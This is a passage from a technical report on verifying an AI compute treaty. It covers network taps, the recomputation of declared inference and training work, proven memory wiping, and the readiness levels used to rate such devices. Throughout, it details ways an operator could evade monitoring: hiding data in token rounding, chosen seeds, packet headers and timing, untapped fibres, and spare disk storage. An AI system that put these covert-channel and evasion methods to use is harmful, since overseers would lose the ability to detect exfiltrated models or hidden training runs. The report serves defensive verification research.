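Timing is the other weakness. Daley points out that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Ten thousand H100s can pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a month, so a broken seal found on a quarterly visit would prove a violation weeks after the model had been taken elsewhere. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for a treaty with a high compute threshold or frequent visits, but a doubtful one otherwise.

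### Why better assurance can make agreement harder

The requirements so far are difficult but compatible, since a device could in principle become more accurate, harder to fool and easier to install all at once. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley argues that two of a treaty's requirements conflict. Access that reassures the verifier also reveals the prover's secrets, so progress on detection can make the prover less willing to be inspected.

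Part of the argument draws on political science research on why arms control is rare. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states want to curb the weapons without limiting the valuable civilian uses. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory that may be full of commercial secrets. A cluster of AI chips is somewhere in between, since it is as visible as a factory but may be shared by customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking whether a run stayed under the threshold could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

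Gargiulo and Kimpson put probes on chips' power cables to look for hidden training. Maia and colleagues (2022), cited by Rahman and Tajdari, showed that the magnetic field around such cables can reveal the structure of the neural network a chip is running. A recording detailed enough to expose disguised training may therefore also reveal the design of an honest laboratory's model. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately used only coarse readings that contain no code, data or model weights.

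Coarse data is safer, but Daley doubts that it stays harmless. A series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and a government could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. It could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to allow for inferences that nobody can draw yet.

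Daley derives a feedback loop from this. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares. Having less data leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. The stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of spying. A technically stronger monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even as its readiness level rises.

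No AI treaty exists in which to observe this loop, so the evidence for it is historical. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven on-site inspections a year. Partly because of that dispute, the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. The loop is not inevitable, because some improvements reduce exposure. If the verifier could trust it, a device that reports only whether a run stayed below the threshold would reassure the verifier more than one that sends raw traffic.

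Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The parties should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else the equipment picks up, and the inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of information beyond that evidence in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do so for a whole regime, against a state. A readiness level would not reveal such leakage, because a network tap can pass every functional test while leaking everything it copies.

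### Other scales

The scale that deals most directly with deception was designed for auditing AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. A first-level audit takes a few weeks, during which the auditors query several versions of one system remotely and see limited private information about it. At the second level, they spend months, interview staff, read extensive internal documents and do some continuous monitoring. The fourth level is continuous verification designed to detect active attempts at deception, and Brundage and colleagues call its result "treaty-grade".

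These levels describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves, which is closer to what a treaty partner wants to know than the maturity of a device. But they would not transfer easily to the reference agreement, because auditors gain confidence at each level mainly by seeing more, and at the fourth they need a full understanding of a company's systems, hardware and governance. A company might give that much access to an auditor under contract, but if Daley is right, China and the United States probably would not give it to each other.

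The hardware firm Amodo describes the field as advancing in steps along two axes, robustness and precision. It doesn't define either, but robustness seems to mean how well a check withstands an opponent, and precision how specific a claim it can settle. Among Amodo's examples, the claim that training follows an agreed set of code and data is much more precise than the claim that a group of chips is doing no training.

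Two axes reveal more than a single number about a power meter that covers a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, and the software that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* follows that rhythm even when it drifts. They tried eight ways of hiding it. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught 87% of those runs, with a target of one false alarm in a thousand honest days. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%.

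All the power data came from a simulation, so the method is at level 3 at best. Even so, more is known about how it performs against a cheat than Ansari's sources knew about the 95% classifier, which has a much higher grade. The method's precision is low because other jobs with a steady rhythm, such as large batches of inference, can set it off. An alarm would therefore justify a question to the operator but not an accusation.

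Integration readiness levels instead rate the connection between technologies. Brian Sauser, a professor of logistics and operations management, told the National Academies workshop that he had wanted a common language for joining technologies of unequal maturity. As reproduced in *Mastering Systems Integration; Readiness Levels* (Muller, 2025), the scale begins when engineers have identified a physical connection between two technologies. It then rises through compatibility and quality assurance to a stage where they have enough control to establish, manage and end the connection.

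That would suit a recomputation system, with its taps and trusted servers. But the control stage needs rethinking for a treaty. In an army vehicle, one organisation decides when to disconnect two parts. In a monitored data centre, an operator who could disconnect the tap at will could cheat, and a verifier who could interfere with the connection could disrupt a rival's industry.

US defence officials were also working in 2024 on operational readiness levels, which would account for the risk from a lack of testing. Under such a scale, an attack that nobody has tried would count against a device. A treaty body could borrow the idea, though it would have many other scales to choose from. Hirshorn counted 41 kinds of readiness and maturity level in use and thought the true number might be ten times higher.

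### What readiness levels are still good for

That abundance is an argument for the old scale, which engineers in many industries already know. Malas, Nolte and Jackson (2011) write in *Limitations of Readiness Levels*, a US Air Force presentation, that readiness levels give developers, system integrators and users a common reference point. The grades from Ansari and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the previous section were hard to compare partly because the assessors had no shared definitions.

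The levels also work well for any function that an opponent cannot influence. A network tap has to copy traffic at line rate (as fast as the cable can carry it) without dropping data. A facility meter has to take at least two readings a second. Engineers can test such functions in the ordinary way, and the result will stay valid until the equipment changes. Adversarial questions, such as whether the operator has laid a second cable around the tap, can be assessed separately.

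The scale can also account for an opponent. Armies use it for equipment that enemies will try to defeat, and the AcqNotes definition of level 9 requires success under mission conditions. Malas and colleagues define a level by what somebody has done with the technology and under what conditions, and those conditions can include a named adversary. Kimpson's current monitor, for example, might be at level 4 against five known disguises on a single chip and have no rating yet against an operator who knows how the detector works. Ansari's double grades are a rough form of the same practice. If assessors always stated the opponent, the date and what the opponent could access, most of the objections about adaptation would be much weaker, but those about leakage and the maker's nationality would remain.

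Naming the opponent in a readiness rating would make the rating political. James Thomsen, a planner of the National Academies workshop, observed that the US defence department uses readiness levels as an "up-down vote" on whether a programme goes ahead, with money and careers at stake. Hirshorn thinks decision makers should treat a level as a description of risk instead. Treaty negotiators would be under even more pressure to treat it as a pass mark. Anyone who wanted to block an agreement could keep proposing a stronger hypothetical attacker, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once stressed the assumptions most favourable to muffling an explosion in an underground cavity. Daley recommends that the parties agree on the threat before testing begins. That would make it harder to dismiss a good result afterwards by imagining a more capable cheat.

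## Network taps: recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Daley recommends agreeing on the threat before testing, which is fairly easy for network taps. A tap has to guard against both the government that owns the data centre, which may want to run undeclared work and get the result out without leaving a record, and the government checking it, which may want to learn more than whether the declaration was true.

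### From light on a cable to evidence

Most of the longer cables in a data centre are optical fibres. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics or power supply, diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light into a second fibre while the rest continues to its destination. A device at the end of the second fibre turns the light back into data, records the time and computes a hash, a short string of fixed length calculated from data of any size. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data or find other data with the same hash. The hash serves as a commitment, a value that ties someone to particular data before they reveal it.

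The verifier receives only the hashes and their timestamps, and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the data behind them. The prover sends that data to a secure facility, which hashes it again. If the new hashes match the originals, the data is what crossed the cable, and the facility can rerun the declared work to check whether that work accounts for the traffic.

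Suppose the device makes one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's answer. If two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs an index showing which answers each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would fill the verifier's storage, but checking a single hash for a whole month would require the facility to rerun a month of work.

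*Fides*, an open-source software testbed, shows the challenge step working on simulated records of chip activity. When a device slipped one training step into each batch of permitted work, a random check caught it about 46% of the time, so the chance of catching it at least once in ten batches is more than 99.7%.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) describes a design for a tap on the links between a data centre and the outside world. Its Secure Gateway Device receives incoming traffic after the outer layer of encryption has been removed. The device hashes the contents of each packet, and rewrites and delays traffic to remove hidden messages.

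A simple version would need a processor that both governments trust, but a chip's designer or factory could hide a function in it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design instead lets each side watch the other's processors. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter on its outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the processor is sending nothing else.

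The verifier's processor could still leak information by sending its hashes slightly early or late, so the hashes pass through a re-timing unit that the prover controls. The verifier uses a splitter on that unit's output to check that the prover hasn't altered them.

The prover has more ways to cheat because it controls the machines that produce the traffic. Packet headers have fields that the sender can fill fairly freely. For example, a client outside the data centre could use port number 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one, and at 1,000 requests a second it could send in about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The gateway overwrites such fields, using random numbers where predictable ones would make connections easy to hijack. Either party could hide a message in random numbers it had chosen, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

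The timing and order of packets can carry messages too. The gateway therefore holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, with a set number for each connection in a set order.

The largest remaining channel for secretly sending data out is the AI's own answers. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs because of rounding, and a checker who tolerates these differences leaves the prover room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could hide about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would send out only about a kilobit a day.

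Rerunning the work exactly would shrink the first channel. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya roughly estimates the hidden capacity of a well-constrained outside link at around 100 bits a second. Sending out the same model at that rate would take about 2,500 years. The estimate still needs checking against real traffic, and Cankaya calls this capacity the most important unknown in deciding whether outside taps are enough. Even 100 bits a second would be useful to a state that left a forbidden model inside the cluster and queried it there, because that rate could carry several tokens of the model's answers each second.

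By one estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. It could consist of a gateway, one verification server and one server running a model. The estimate seems reasonable for a demonstration, since most of the parts can be bought, but it leaves out the cost of securing a real building.

### Outside links and inside links

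To use a monitored cluster secretly, an operator has to get instructions in, run the work and get the results out. Outside taps can catch the first and last steps. Taps inside the building can catch the work itself, but they are harder to install. Cankaya compares three positions:

| Position | What the tap records | Proposed coverage | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Instructions, prompts, answers and files | Everything | Under 0.01% |
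| Links between chips and storage | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a model | Hashes of everything | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between chips | Fragments of calculations, such as the updates that chips share during training | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

The difference in cost comes mostly from traffic volume. A unit of 256 H100s serving chatbot customers sends less than one gigabit a second to the outside world, while the links joining it to other units can carry about 205 terabits a second. Even if outside traffic were 100 times greater than estimated, the tap hardware for a 200,000-chip data centre would cost about $885,000. For comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 cluster cost about $9.3 billion.

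There is too much traffic between chips to store it all, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect randomly chosen links to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million, or 0.2% of the unit's value, the bottom of the range. A small sample can be useful because the operator cannot predict which link the switch will choose, and each fragment of traffic is nearly unique to the calculation that produced it.

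The taps inside the data centre would have to be installed in phases because many existing links have too little light to divert some to a tap. Diverting 5% is workable on single-mode fibre, which is used over longer distances, but even that is mostly impractical on the cheaper multimode fibre common within a unit. Replacing the optical parts in an existing data centre would cost about 1% of the total, compared with about 0.1% if the buyer had specified suitable parts from the start. Splitters may also make links fail more often. Measurements at Meta showed that some links already received much weaker light than others, and a training run can stall when a single link fails.

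Copper cables are harder still to tap, because glass splitters don't work on them. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with copper, and copying that traffic would require changes to the switches or to signal-repeating chips, the manufacturers' cooperation, and at least a year before production could start. Google's newest pods of TPUs, its own AI chips, can hold more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap between pods. If each chip did as much useful work as an H100 at half speed, such a pod would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a month. Under the reference agreement, inspectors would then depend on the outside and storage taps to notice the run.

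### Capturing traffic at full speed

The first milestone is to hash everything on a cable at its full line rate. Financial markets have come closest to meeting it. The German stock exchange records trading traffic with dozens of devices built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues had run the gateway only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one 100-gigabit link.

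Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a server with a 32-core processor could hash artificial traffic at 400 gigabits a second when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A more compact Nvidia network processor levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second. A full server on every cable is unlikely to suit a site with 10,000 links, so Amodo Design expects some verification plans to need FPGAs or custom chips. It had not yet built an FPGA version or tested the newer 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit links.

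Small packets are a bigger problem for treaty verification than for ordinary monitoring, because the operator chooses the packet sizes and could flood a passive tap with tiny packets to make it miss something. A chatbot that streams its answer one token at a time already sends packets of about 200 bytes. The data centre's outside links carry so little traffic that a tap could probably cope with ordinary use, but a treaty device would have to pass tests of the worst case the operator could create.

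The hashing test supports readiness level 3, because it worked on a bench without an AI workload. The pilot that Amodo is building on a rack of H200s could provide evidence for level 4. The firm described the pilot in a post written after 28 July 2026 but gave no results.

### Keeping secrets from leaking through the tap

Sending hashes instead of data protects the prover only if the data is hard to guess. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if every packet held one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible packet in advance and look up the answers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering about 100 packets with one hash.

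Neither group has resolved a conflict between using the fastest algorithms and letting the prover check for leaks. The two fastest types of algorithm in the 400-gigabit tests, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key. Amodo Design sees the secrecy as a possible advantage, because a prover without the key could not forge a record. But in the gateway design, the prover also needs the key to recompute the hashes and confirm that the device is not leaking, and a prover with the key may be able to construct different data with the same hash. BLAKE3, the one algorithm tested that needs no key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. The verifier could perhaps disclose each key after the traffic had passed, but the prover would then discover a leak only after it had happened.

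Taps inside the data centre present a harder problem, because a laboratory may not be able to regenerate the traffic between its chips exactly, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. Cankaya suggests that these taps could store the sampled fragments instead of hashes. The verifier's equipment would then contain pieces of the laboratory's calculations, which the hashes were meant to prevent.

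The protections against leaks exist as a written design. Cankaya and colleagues say the setup still needs to be tested in practice and that specialists in cybersecurity and physical security should attack it. A suitable test would give the prover's engineers a working device and ask them to find anything in its output beyond the agreed hashes.

### Showing that no cable is untapped

A single 400-gigabit fibre left untapped could carry the one-terabyte model out in 20 seconds. An untapped fibre is therefore far more dangerous than most of the channels that the gateway removes, but Amodo lists assurance that taps have been installed properly among the components that are not on track.

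Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is physically monitoring the building, which their design does not cover. Their device would also miss messages sent by radio, through the power lines or as changes in heat. They list channels that bypass the taps as a problem that still needs work.

Checking should be easiest at the edge of the site, where relatively few fibres leave the building. Inside, a 256-chip unit of the kind Cankaya costed has 256 links to other units, so a site with 100,000 such chips would have about 100,000 links to check. It would help if operators ran the outside, storage and chip-to-chip networks on separate cables instead of letting them share switches, and if the verifier placed several taps along a route so it could spot traffic missing from one of them.

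These are recommendations on paper. A convincing test would let a red team with the operator's level of access hide a fibre or a transmitter in a working data hall, then check whether inspectors found it before anyone could have used it to send a model out.

### Inspection by both sides

FPGAs have an advantage here because somebody who tampers with the chip at the factory does not know what circuit the buyer will later load onto it. Infodas, a German company, sells an FPGA network card that it configures in a secure facility, and the card is approved for networks carrying German, EU and NATO secrets. This approval is good evidence that one alliance can satisfy itself about such a device, but it is little help in predicting whether China would accept the same card.

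Earlier devices for removing hidden messages from traffic also relied on a single trusted owner. With the gateway design, the two governments would have less to inspect together, because each could build its own processors and they would mainly need to agree on the splitters, the housing and the wiring. MIRI's system overview similarly keeps the parts essential to security as small as possible and separate from the powerful machines that rerun the work.

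As of the April 2026 paper, this joint inspection was still a proposal. Demonstrating it would require two teams that do not trust each other to examine and operate the same device. Cankaya and colleagues intend the gateway's specification to be fully open source, so engineers in both countries could build copies and attack them before their governments reach any agreement.

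## Recomputation: rerunning declared work to check it

A hash commits a data centre's operator to a record of its traffic, but the verifier must still check whether the record is accurate. Recomputation does this by rerunning the work that supposedly produced the data and comparing the results. The fullest design is in Naci Cankaya's system overview, which MIRI published in June 2026, but it has not been built.

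### From a hash to a verdict

Suppose an operator declares that a hall of accelerators only answers chatbot customers. Under the design in the MIRI paper, a check would go as follows:

1. The prover keeps the traffic that the taps hashed and writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes cover which customer's answer.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice into an auditing room inside the prover's data centre, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
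3. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes and the details needed to rerun the work, such as the model, the type of chip and the software version.
4. At least three small clusters check the data against the hashes and rerun the work. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last, and their parts come from different suppliers.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves through equipment that both sides can watch.

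When nothing is wrong, the verdict can be as short as the list of hashes the clusters checked. A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the prover may have lied about the work or its details, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room, and the parties investigate that too.

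A cluster fast enough to rerun a large model contains chips too complex for anyone to vouch for, even the government that supplied them. Cankaya therefore has a small, simple device compare the rerun's output with the output the prover claimed. The device gives off-the-shelf accelerators the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised accelerator cannot fake a match.

### How many records to check

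Rerunning everything would take as many chips as the original work, so the verifier reruns a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k independent draws all turn up honest records is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% of records false and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reaching the same confidence at other values of f takes roughly 3/f checks, or about 3,000 if 0.1% of records are false.

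The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 accelerators might answer 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks would reveal as much about them as about a site a hundredth as large. However, a cheat gains more from an undetected 1% at a larger site. In a hall of 10,000 H100s running at half speed, 1% of the computing would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 200,000 such chips, it would take about 58 days, but by then a verifier making 300 checks a day would have made more than 17,000 and would almost certainly have caught the cheating.

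These figures assume that the prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, that every check of a false record exposes it, and that honest records always pass. If checks miss half of the false records they test, the 95% falls to 78%. If 1% of honest records fail by accident, 300 checks at a completely honest site would raise at least one alarm 95% of the time, as often as at a site where 1% of the records are false.

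The formula also counts records rather than FLOP, the unit the treaty uses. A prover could put a lot of forbidden computing into a few very large records, so the verifier should sample records in proportion to the computing declared in each. This sampling would still miss any work that left no record.

Cankaya expects some innocent mismatches, such as those caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and wants the parties to measure how often they happen and agree beforehand on how to investigate them. The aim is to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a state will hold back if the chance of discovery multiplied by what it would lose from discovery exceeds what it expects to gain. It would lose less if it could plausibly blame a malfunction.

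### Why the same work gives different numbers

Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 and rounds to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

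An accelerator does billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many customers' requests the chips process together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. A language model scores every possible next token, and when two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can change which one is higher. The rest of the answer may then be different too.

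Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking each token against the text that came before it. Chatbots also choose tokens with deliberate randomness, usually by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them exactly. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens then matched.

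For the others, the method measures how badly the recorded token lost:

gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The letter v marks the token selected in the verifier's rerun, and p marks the one in the prover's record. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. A gap of 0.01 would suggest that rounding reversed a near tie, while a gap of 3 would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

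The threshold comes from honest runs on hardware the verifier trusts. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same models on two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200, using one chip and then four, and pooled the results to measure how much honest runs vary. Pooling more setups makes false alarms rarer but cheating harder to detect. For one of the models, a different software package produced differences as large as those from a shortcut the test was supposed to catch, so they left that package out of the main results for that model. Rival states would have to negotiate such choices.

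### What DiFR catches

The experiments used about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups of three models. The table shows how many tokens the method needed to detect four changes reliably.

| Change from the declared set-up | Two models with 8 billion parameters | One model with 30 billion, with a tolerance covering both chip types |
|---|---|---|
| Model's numbers shortened to 4 bits | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
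| Wrong seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Model's working memory shortened to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Reliably detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliable with the standard score |

When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest change in the largest model.

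Karvonen and colleagues report how well the method separates honest work from altered work when it may flag at most 1% of honest samples. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the 4-bit change scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. But a 1% limit is too loose for a treaty, because a verifier that checked 300 samples a day could expect up to three false alarms a day. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but a million tokens make only about 3,300 samples of 300 tokens, too few to show that false alarms are as rare as one in a million checks.

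The opponent in these tests was a company cutting costs. Karvonen and colleagues tried one disguise, in which the provider adjusted the temperature so that a simpler test would not detect anything unusual. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while DiFR kept working. A state hiding a training run would be easier to catch in one respect, because the results of training would look nothing like the declared chatbot answers. But it would also be more dangerous, because it could use the answers to carry information out.

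A prover that could choose the random seed could hide information in answers that would still pass recomputation. By trying 1,000 seeds and keeping the one whose answer suited it, the prover could hide about 10 bits in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues have the customer choose the seed, but under a treaty the customer might be working with the prover. A fixed rule for generating seeds, which neither side could influence, would close this gap.

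In a second version of the method, the operator saves a compressed fingerprint of the internal values the model computes for each token. This version detects the 4-bit change after only two tokens, but it doesn't check whether the model generated the text. An operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and save a matching fingerprint. The token check is therefore more important for catching smuggled data.

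### Removing the tolerance

If the verifier could reproduce the rounding exactly, the parties would not need to agree on a threshold for mismatches. Cankaya tries this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) with software that imitates an Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. The software adds numbers in the same order as the chip and looks up some results in tables, including a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible input to one instruction. The operator would only have to log how many requests the chips processed together at each step, because the other details that affect rounding stay fixed.

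The software reproduced the work of a small model, Qwen3 4B. Cankaya has not optimised it for speed and does not yet know how much delay a verifier could tolerate.

Exact replay also depends on knowing what the chip's software does, and Nvidia does not publish the code of its main library for matrix multiplication. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), engineers inferred the library's order of addition from experiments and wrote their own version, whose results matched the library's bit for bit on Nvidia's H100, GB200 and GB300 chips. Verifiers might have to repeat this work for each new library or chip, and a laboratory may use custom software.

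### Why inference is easier to check than training

Chatbot answers are convenient to rerun because the model stays the same, the prompt is short, and each answer can be checked separately. The verifier can also process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which often lets a chip do three to five times as much work.

Training changes the model at every step, so to rerun one step, the verifier needs the training data and a snapshot of the model from just before that step. For a large model, the snapshot takes up several terabytes. The taps are also harder to arrange for training than for serving customers. For serving, the MIRI paper suggests drawing the monitored boundary around a few hundred accelerators, so that little more than text and occasional files crosses it. A training run may occupy a whole cluster, so either the boundary has to surround all of it or the taps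 have to record the much heavier traffic between chips.

Rounding errors also build up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that reruns both training and inference. In tests, its error grew with the length of the stretch it replayed but stayed within the system's tolerance. Shorter stretches reduce the error, but the operator then has to stop more often to compute hashes, which slows training.

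Inference checks and training checks address different violations of the reference agreement. If a government reports that a cluster is serving customers while it trains an undeclared model, inference checks should reveal this because the traffic will not match the declared answers. If a laboratory declares a training run and then uses twice the declared computing, only a training check will show it. Inference checks could therefore confirm that most halls are doing permitted work, leaving a smaller number of declared training halls to watch closely.

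The training check might not have to be as exact. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every pass through a model, because a treaty might allow only approved models or ban certain uses. Under the reference agreement, a verifier only needs to know how much computing a run used. Counting the training steps and confirming the size of a random sample of them would give it most of what it needs.

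### Amodo's pilot and the memory problem

In its pilot, Amodo will use DiFR to check traffic tapped from a rack of H200s. The pilot had no results when the firm described it. H200s are a good starting point because Karvonen and colleagues used the same chip for their reference runs. The pilot should at least show whether software can reassemble answers from hashed traffic and rerun them without constant false alarms. It would not show what happens when the operator tries to cheat.

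Recomputation checks only results that leave the monitored machines, so such a pilot would miss a hidden training run that kept its half-finished model in their memory for weeks and sent nothing out. If the verifier could make the operator periodically erase all of that memory and prove it had done so, the hidden run would lose its progress.

The verifier needs more than a machine's own report that it has erased its memory. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post about Amodo's experiments, describes filling the memory with values calculated from a random key that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and sets a deadline. A machine that had kept something else in those locations would have to recalculate the missing values, which the method makes too slow to finish in time. The experiments assumed a deadline of one millisecond. The processor could do about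 40,900 of the necessary calculations in that time, but recovering one missing value would take at least 65,536.

Producing values this hard to recover takes a lot of extra work. An early version would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes. Filling separate pieces of memory in parallel is much faster. samdorey estimates that one server in a rack of GB200s would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the server's time, plus the time to reload the model.

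Disks are the main difficulty. A one-terabyte drive started at its advertised speed but slowed after about 12 gibibytes, and filling it took roughly an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. The GB200 figures are scaled up from smaller tests on an H200 server and its drive. The only complete wipe in the post was of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with two gigabytes of memory.

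It is also unclear how much data would survive a wipe. samdorey expects a minimal operating system could bring the unwipeable memory below one gibibyte. But solid-state drives contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach, and an operator who rewrote the drive's firmware could hide data there. One outside reading of Amodo's estimates puts this spare storage at more than 100 terabytes per rack, assuming the published figures are for single devices. That could hold a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model. Amodo is considering whether data centres could keep their disks outside the racks, which would avoid both the delay and the hiding place.

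Messages cross a data centre's network in microseconds, so a machine could fetch a missing value from a neighbour within the one-millisecond deadline. Cankaya writes in the MIRI paper that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a verifier on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's. Until somebody does, the operator would have to disconnect the machines during the wipe or wipe all of them at once.

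### A shared data centre or a mathematical proof

The main alternative to three clusters is a single one that everybody trusts. Harack and colleagues, who proposed the digital perimeters, also considered having engineers from both governments verify a data centre's building, chips and software before any secrets went in. Both governments would then accept its results. With only one cluster, the parties would have no disagreements between machines to settle.

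The difficulty is making chips that both sides can trust. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. The change left the chip's layout intact and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to make mutually trusted chips a much lower priority.

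Three separately trusted clusters avoid that problem, but their parts come from different suppliers, so they will round numbers differently from one another and from the prover's machine. The design therefore depends on DiFR or exact replay working across different hardware, where DiFR performed worst. Each government would also need suitable machines from suppliers it trusts, or at least a trustworthy device to supervise machines it doesn't trust.

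Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted cluster of either kind. They let a prover show a verifier that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the private inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues call current proofs impractical for inference, citing an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Cankaya is more optimistic because the prover would need to prove only a sample of answers, each in one pass. In a published test, one accelerator took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proof failed that day, one could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of answers were false.

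That calculation may be too optimistic. Karvonen and colleagues also count 986 seconds for a preparatory step, which would more than double the computing needed if the prover had to repeat it for every proof. Cankaya's estimate for a model 100 times larger, which needs ten times as many accelerators, extrapolates well beyond the tested sizes. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so they would have to imitate the chips' rounding, and nobody knows how much computing that would add.

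### What remains to be demonstrated

Four milestones stand between the present experiments and a system that rivals could use:

- Secure recomputation servers. Three clusters from separate suppliers would have to rerun the same records and reach the same verdict, first on ordinary work and then while a red team controls one of them. Cankaya has not settled how to install the machines, supply them with power or feed data to them without opening a path for leaks. The room might hold only three racks, so guarding it would be easier than guarding a data hall, but even a few leaked bits could matter.
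- Fast proven wiping. The next test should wipe a complete rack, including its disks and network switches, while the operator tries to preserve a model. A time of under an hour would make frequent wipes affordable.
- Controlled reporting. Arms-control engineers have built systems that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no, but these systems run far simpler programs. An auditing machine could also leak one bit each time it deliberately produced an error, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of errors. A red team should plant a secret in the room and try to get it out through the verdicts.
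- Training checks. Participants at a May 2026 meeting on verification, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), considered it feasible with current methods to prove which model is running, but named the assurance of training as a direction for future research. Two groups there discussed zero-knowledge proofs of how much computing a training run used. A useful first test would be to rerun randomly chosen steps of a run that occupies several hundred accelerators, after a red team has secretly added extra steps.

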